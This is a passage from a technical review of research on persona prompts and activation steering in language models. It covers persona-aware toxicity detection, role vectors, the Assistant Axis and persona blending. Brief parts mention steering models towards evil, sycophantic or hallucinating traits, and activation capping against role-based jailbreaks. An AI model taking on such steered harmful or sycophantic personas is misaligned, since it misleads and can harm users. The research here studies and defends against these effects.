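Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026), in *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, do not try to predict a single majority label. Their aim is to predict how people of a given gender and ethnicity label social media posts. They used eight groups from a dataset that records who labelled each post, such as Asian men and Black women, and eight open models. Each model labelled every post under four prompts:

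- The default prompt defines offensiveness and names no group. It does contain a role, since it calls the model a helpful assistant and an expert in linguistic analysis.
- The persona prompt tells the model to imagine being, for example, a Black woman and how she would feel about the post.
- The value profile prompt describes the group's values. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote each profile from 14 posts on which annotators had disagreed, seven that the group found offensive and seven that it did not.
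- The optimised prompt starts from the persona prompt. GPT-4o repeatedly criticised and rewrote it to raise accuracy, using 100 labelled posts for training and 100 for validation.

A value profile is a data-derived persona that summarises how people judged texts rather than how they write. It can so include information that a demographic label lacks, such as a tolerance for swearing but not for jokes about disability. Fourteen posts are too few to describe a whole group reliably, though, and a different sample might give a different profile.

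Atil and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare the prompts on all 64 combinations of model and group. The persona prompt was significantly better than the default in 34 cases and worse in seven. The value profile was better in 42 and worse in eight, and the optimised prompt was better in 43 and worse in five. Most studies of demographic personas have found less clear benefits.

Some of the benefit probably comes from changing how readily the models flag posts. Atil and colleagues noticed that models called posts offensive less often when given a persona. Asian men labelled only 37% of posts offensive, and value profiles improved predictions for them on seven of the eight models. Hispanic women labelled 65% offensive, the highest share of any group, and the profiles made predictions for them worse on six models and better on none. White men fit the pattern less well, since they labelled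 57% offensive and predictions for them also improved on seven models. Still, the pattern resembles the results on HateXplain, where milder roles scored better because the models flagged too much.

### A small classifier that learns from four answers

Atil and colleagues then combined the four answers from each model. They first tried weighted votes, in which more accurate prompts count for more. One method weights a prompt with accuracy a by log(a / (1 − a)), which is 0.85 at 70% accuracy and 1.10 at 75%. With three prompts at 70% and one at 75%, any three still outvote the fourth, and the most accurate prompt only decides ties. Such a vote therefore differs little from a simple majority when the prompts are about equally accurate.

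Their best method was a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two classes. Its only input was the four yes-or-no answers. These can form just 16 patterns, so the trained SVM amounts to a 16-row table that gives a final label for each pattern. It could learn, for example, that posts flagged only by the default prompt are usually harmless to Asian men, or that the value profile should override the other prompts. A weighted vote can't represent every such table. The researchers trained a separate SVM for each model and group, so the table can differ between groups.

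The table below shows F1 scores for the four models without extra reasoning training, averaged over the eight groups with equal weight:

| Model | Default | Persona | Value profile | Optimised | Weighted vote | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
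| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The SVM had the highest average on every model, but its lead over the best single prompt ranged from less than 0.01 on the larger Llama to about 0.03 on the smaller Qwen. On the larger Llama, most of the gain came from adding a persona to one prompt, and the other three prompts added very little.

The SVM significantly outperformed the default prompt in 58 of 64 cases, the persona prompt in 51, the value profile in 47 and the optimised prompt in 44. It was significantly worse than each in at most one case. For Hispanic women, it beat the default prompt on only three of the eight models. The paper's own significance tests do not support the statement in its text that the SVM beat the single prompts in all cases. The result is still strong, since no single prompt was nearly as consistent.

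The SVM also had an advantage unrelated to personas, because it learned from a fifth of each group's labels (about 6,400 for white women and 94 for the smallest group). These labels show how often the group finds posts offensive, so the SVM can correct a model that flags too much or too little. The unweighted vote counts every two-two tie among the four prompts as offensive, whereas the SVM can learn which way to resolve each kind of tie.

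### Do the gains come from personas or from voting?

Voting can help even without personas. Before labelling their generated texts, Zhang and colleagues tested their six judges on HateXplain posts, using one plain question. The judges' individual F1 scores averaged 0.779, while the four-of-six voting rule scored 0.821. The team chose that rule because it scored best on those posts, but the three-of-six rule also beat the judges' average, at 0.794. The four-of-six vote was barely better than the two best judges, which each scored 0.818 on their own.

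In the narrative-similarity study, single answers were about 66% accurate. Combining the three models' answers under one persona raised accuracy to about 71%, and combining all the personas as well raised it to 75.8%. So roughly half of the gain came from combining models alone.

Much of the other half may be simple repetition. When the researchers ran each persona ten times per item, its answers matched its most common answer only 82% of the time on average. Some of the disagreement between a taxi driver persona and a nurse persona is therefore randomness that would also appear between two runs of the taxi driver persona. Comparing the personas' vote with the vote from 31 runs of a single prompt without a persona would measure what the personas add. Fröhling and colleagues used this kind of baseline in their survey study, repeating the prompt without a persona once for every survey participant.

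The personas differed by more than randomness. Upravitelev and colleagues kept only the most common of each persona's ten answers, which removes much of the noise, and then measured agreement between personas with Krippendorff's alpha. It was 0.73 on Qwen, 0.72 on Gemma and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, so the personas still disagreed. Across all 93 combinations of persona and model, alpha fell to 0.42, which again suggests that changing the model adds a lot of variety. Thirty-one paraphrases of a plain prompt might also disagree, so a second control should vary the wording without assigning a role.

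Atil and colleagues found that the SVM did better with all four prompts than with the best two or three, which suggests that each prompt contributes something. But the prompts also differ in wording, and the study does not include an SVM trained on four prompts without demographic information. Such prompts could ask whether a post would offend anyone, most people or only a very sensitive reader. Their answers would reflect several thresholds for offence, and the SVM would learn from the group's labels which one fits.

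Swapping the personas would be another test, similar to shuffling the annotators' backgrounds. The SVM for Asian men would learn from answers given in the role of, say, white women, and still predict Asian men's labels. If its accuracy did not fall, that accuracy would come from training on the group's labels rather than from the persona's identity.

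## Can roles be set and blended inside the model?

Most of the methods so far describe the role in text. Activation steering instead adds numbers to the model's internal state while it runs. The basic version needs no training, unlike PRISM's adapter, but it requires access to the model's internals, so outside developers can use it only on open models.

### How a role becomes a vector

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To compute a role vector, researchers record the activations at one layer with the role and without it, average each set, and subtract:

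v = mean activation with the role − mean activation without the role

For character traits, the second average often comes from responses that show the opposite trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes software that takes a trait such as "evil" and a description, generates prompts that elicit evil and harmless responses, and computes the difference between the two averages.

Steering then replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the role or trait.

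This example uses two numbers per activation, though real activations contain thousands. Suppose a model's activations on two health questions are (1, 1) and (3, 0) without a role, and (2, 2) and (4, 3) in the role of a doctor. The averages are (2, 0.5) and (3, 2.5), and the doctor vector is the difference between them, (1, 2). If a new question produces the activation (3, 1), adding the vector with α = 1 moves it to (4, 3).

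Suppose the later layers compute the log odds of writing "hypertension" instead of "high blood pressure" as the second number minus half the first. Steering raises the log odds from −0.5 to 1, and the probability of "hypertension" from 38% to 73%. In this simple example, the vector adds 1.5 to the log odds on every question, whether or not the technical term suits the reader. The later layers of a real model respond in more complicated ways, but steering still adds the same vector on every question, whereas a role prompt can affect the activations differently each time.

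Researchers can also remove a role vector from an activation by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it. If the activation is (3, 1) and the role vector points along (1, 2), that part is (1, 2), and subtracting it leaves (2, −1).

### Twenty-nine roles on exam questions

In *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025) computed vectors for 29 roles, most of them occupations. They tested the vectors on seven open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using 2,457 MMLU questions in eight fields. For each role, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 128 requests that a person in that role might make. The role's vector is the average activation on these requests minus the average on 128 general requests. Because the chemist vector is computed from requests a chemist might make, it may represent chemistry as a topic more than the role of a chemist.

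They report detailed results for Qwen-7B-Chat. This table converts some of their relative changes into accuracies:

| Role | Field | No vector | Strength 1 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | Mathematics | 24% | 24% | 30% |
| Software engineer | Computing and electronics | 46% | 50% | 51% |
| Doctor | Medicine | 62% | 65% | 62% |
| Lawyer | Law | 54% | 56% | 56% |
| Economist | Economics | 49% | 50% | 50% |
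| Psychologist | Psychology | 66% | 66% | 66% |

The gains are hard to trust because Potertì and colleagues chose the best layer and token position for each role on the same questions they used to report results. Judging by their total number of model runs, they tried roughly 200 combinations for each role and strength. If adding a vector changed the result on 10% of the 287 maths questions at random, the net change would typically be about 5 questions in either direction, but the best of 200 independent attempts would gain about 15, or 5 percentage points. Attempts at neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but selection could still explain much of the gain in the table.

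Without a vector, Qwen's accuracy in maths was about what guessing would achieve. The electronics technician vector raised it by just as much as the mathematician vector did, and the geneticist and chemist vectors raised it nearly as much. The study scored the model by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, so a vector could have raised accuracy merely by changing the model's preference among those letters.

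To check whether the vectors represented the intended roles, the team added them while asking the model what a symbol such as a black diamond represents. Claude judged the reply to be related to the role for only 16% of the vectors that had raised accuracy in the role's own field. The effects of removing vectors also had little to do with the role. Without the teacher vector, accuracy in medicine fell from 62% to 22%, and accuracy in every other field fell by at least a quarter. Removing the mathematician vector changed little in any field, including mathematics.

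The paper concludes that changing activations has a greater effect than role prompts, but it did not test role prompts itself. It relies on the results of Zheng and colleagues, whose roles also looked much better when they picked the best one in hindsight. *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025) did compare the two methods. It splits activations into more interpretable features and builds a vector from those that role prompts activate most strongly and often. On reasoning benchmarks, this vector performed about as well as the role prompt in most cases.

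### Seven traits in writing and grading

In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) steered models in two tasks, writing short school answers and grading them. They steered towards seven traits (evil, apathetic, hallucinating, humorous, impolite, optimistic and sycophantic) and their opposites. The ten assignments covered science and English for grades 8 to 10. Each model wrote 100 answers for each trait or opposite and 100 without steering, and GPT-5.2 scored them from 0 to 1.

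| Model | Average change when steered towards a trait | Largest drop | Significant changes, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.172 | −0.420 (humorous) | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.021 | −0.063 (hallucinating) | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | between the two Qwen models | −0.443 (evil) | 7 |

(The average ignores whether a change was up or down.)

Steering mostly made answers worse. On Qwen3-4B, even the "serious" and "factual" directions lowered the scores, so the vectors seem to have disrupted the model more than they changed its style. The failures included invented evidence, contradictions and planning notes that leaked into the answer. The differences between models are harder to interpret because Wu and Henriksson multiplied every vector by 2 without adjusting for its length, so some models may have been steered more strongly than others.

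Scores on Qwen3-4B also changed more for English assignments (0.261 on average) than for science assignments (0.070). Interpreting a story leaves more room for a trait to affect the content than answering a question about cell membranes.

In the grading experiment, each model graded the same 4,500 generated answers, first without steering and then steered towards each trait or its opposite. Models steered towards "evil" or "impolite" graded more harshly, and those steered towards "good" or "optimistic" graded more leniently. Average grades shifted by at most 0.030 on the two Qwen models. On gpt-oss-20b, the "good" direction raised the average grade by 0.233, from 0.525 to 0.758. Qwen3-4B gave the same answers an average of 0.760 without steering, so the choice of model could affect grades as much as the strongest trait.

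As in the hate speech studies, the effect was mainly a change in overall severity, and it was about the same for every type of simulated student. The generated answers had no human grades, so the experiment cannot show whether the change made the grades more or less accurate. It also did not test giving the model the same traits through prompts.

### Does a vector work better than a prompt?

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) made a direct comparison in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, testing six occupational roles on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They separated role from topic by computing each vector from the same 90 questions, answered with and without the role prompt. Only 15 of the questions belonged to the role's own field. An answer counted as a success if a judge model rated it coherent and fully in role.

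At temperature 1, Qwen succeeded 9.3% of the time without a role, 32.0% with the vector and 34.6% with the prompt. A random vector of the same size had no significant effect, so the vector's direction mattered. On questions in the role's own field, the prompt did much better than the vector, with 80.0% against 55.6%. Combining the prompt with the vector at low strength beat the prompt alone by 5.0 to 7.8 points in the five settings where answers stayed coherent enough. Steering did not make the role last longer over 30-turn conversations.

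Llama's vectors were also consistent across extractions and clearly different from one another, but they hardly affected its answers. The vector raised success by 7.0 points at temperature 0 and had no significant effect at higher temperatures. A vector can therefore identify a role reliably without being useful for producing it.

Subtracting averages may simply be a poor way to steer Llama. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared this method with trained steering methods on character traits, at equal coherence. On Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting averages scored 49.8 for trait alignment, while the best trained method scored 99.1. The gap was much smaller on Qwen2.5-7B, where the scores were 74.8 and 87.2.

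### Where the default assistant lies

A role vector measures how far a role is from the model's default behaviour, but that default is also a kind of role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped it alongside 275 other roles, including consultant and ghost, in *The Assistant Axis*, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions under five prompts per role. The researchers averaged the activations from answers that a judge model rated as in role, then looked for the directions in which these averages varied most.

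The main direction was similar in all three models. Characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the full range from the evaluators' end. On the next nine directions, it was much nearer the middle.

Professional roles are therefore already close to the default. This could help explain why prompting a model with "You are an analyst" improves accuracy so little, although Lu and colleagues did not measure accuracy for each role.

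The Assistant Axis is the average default activation minus the average activation across roles. Projecting a response's activation onto this axis gives its position along that direction, which measures how far the response departs from the default. Suppose the default average is (5, 1) and the role average is (1, 4). The axis is then (4, −3), or (0.8, −0.6) when scaled to length 1, and a response with activation (x, y) has position 0.8x − 0.6y. The default average is at 3.4, the role average is at −1.6, and a response with activation (3, 2) is at 1.2, slightly closer to the default.

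In simulated conversations without a role prompt, the models stayed near the default when helping with code or writing but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. Predictions based on the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the next response's position.

The position measures how far a model has moved from the assistant, but not which role it has moved towards. An angel and a demon are about equally far away, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. Across roles, the correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52.

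Lu and colleagues also used the axis to control behaviour. Their method, activation capping, moves a response up to a threshold only if its position falls below it. With a threshold of 2, the response at 1.2 would move up by 0.8 and the default at 3.4 would stay where it is. This cut harmful responses to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four benchmarks of knowledge, maths, instruction following and emotional intelligence. They chose the settings using these same tests, so results on new tests might be worse. Still, intervening only when necessary probably helps, since Anthropic found that steering against a trait throughout a response can lower MMLU accuracy.

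### Which layers carry a persona?

*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of three 32-layer models. For each of 14 personas, defined by personality, ethics or politics, the models read statements that fit the persona and statements that did not. The researchers measured how well each layer's activations separated the two groups.

The two groups of statements were most clearly separated in the final third of the layers. For agreeableness in Llama 3, the silhouette score rose from 0.50 in an early layer to 0.79 in the last. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when statements lie much closer to their own group than to the other. In Llama's last layer, the five ethical personas shared 17.6% of the numbers in the activation, while the four political personas shared 9.4%. It may therefore be harder to change one ethical view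 without affecting others.

These results come from models reading opinions, not playing roles. Cintas and colleagues also did not change any activations, so the best layer for recognising a persona may not be the best one for steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues added their vectors at layer 12, well before the final third. Few layers remain to act on a vector added near the end. Activation capping, however, worked best from the middle to the later layers, so no single location suits every intervention.

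### Blending two roles

The simplest way to blend two role vectors is to move along the straight line between them:

v(t) = (1 − t)v₁ + t·v₂

At t = 0.5, each role contributes half. The aim is for every response to come from one intermediate character, as it is when personas are merged in words.

The straight line can fail to produce such a character. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) includes an example that blends a paediatrician who avoids conflict with a combative trial lawyer. Asked how to respond to public criticism from a colleague, the halfway blend began, "I would both appreciate and challenge the criticism," and then argued for each side in turn.

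Xu and colleagues attribute this to how realistic personas are arranged in activation space. Suppose the paediatrician is at (4, 0), the lawyer at (0, 2), and other known personas at (4, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 3). The midpoint of the straight line from the paediatrician to the lawyer is (2, 1), which is 2.2 units from the nearest persona. Steering the model there puts it in a state that none of the known personas produces. The halfway point of a path through the known personas is instead (3, 3), which is itself a known persona and therefore a coherent character.

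The actual method works in four steps:

1. Compute vectors for about 2,000 personas and link each one to its nearest neighbours.
2. Give each link a length that counts movement in rare directions as longer.
3. Find the shortest route between the two chosen personas and smooth it into a curve.
4. Add a point from that curve to the model's activations.

Halfway along the curved path between the paediatrician and lawyer roles, the model's response calmly acknowledged the valid criticisms and asked for a follow-up meeting to present evidence.

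The benefit was largest for the quarter of pairs whose curved path was longest relative to the straight line. On 50 such pairs, coherence at the halfway point was 0.66 with the curve and 0.43 with the line, compared with 0.72 for the original personas. Three people also rated 100 dialogues for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5. Dialogues from the curved path averaged 3.82 and those from the straight line 3.41. The gap was wider for the pairs with the relatively longest curves (3.91 against 3.18) and almost disappeared where the two paths nearly coincided (3.72 against 3.65).

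The coherence score is the average similarity between responses over 20 turns, so a character that repeats itself also scores well. The human ratings are better evidence of improvement. Much of that improvement may come from passing through known personas. For the difficult pairs on Llama, average coherence along the whole path was 0.58 with the straight line, 0.67 with an unsmoothed route through known personas, and 0.72 with the full method.

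If a known persona lies near the halfway point, a much simpler method might be to put that persona's description in the prompt. The study does not compare its method with this one, or with a prompt that describes the desired compromise directly.

### Predicting accuracy on a new task

None of these studies shows that a role's vector, or its position among other roles, predicts accuracy on a new task. Potertì and colleagues tested each vector outside its own field, but without first predicting the results. At strength 3, the mathematician vector raised Qwen's accuracy in computing and electronics by 5 points and lowered it in psychology by 9.

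The evidence for predicting behaviour is better. Anthropic found that the activation of a trait vector before a response begins predicts whether the response will show that trait. In *PersonaManifold*, the distance between personas helped predict which of two would behave more like a third. On Llama, distance along the curved paths predicted this correctly 68.2% of the time, compared with 62.1% for straight-line distance and 50% for guessing. These were relatively easy cases, since one of the two personas was always among the 5% most similar to the third and the other among the 20% least similar.

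To test whether activations predict accuracy, researchers could record a model's activations under 50 role prompts, relate them to accuracy on one task, and use that relation to predict the same roles' accuracy on another. The predictions would have to be more accurate than assuming that a role changes nothing, which is close to true for most expert roles on exam questions.
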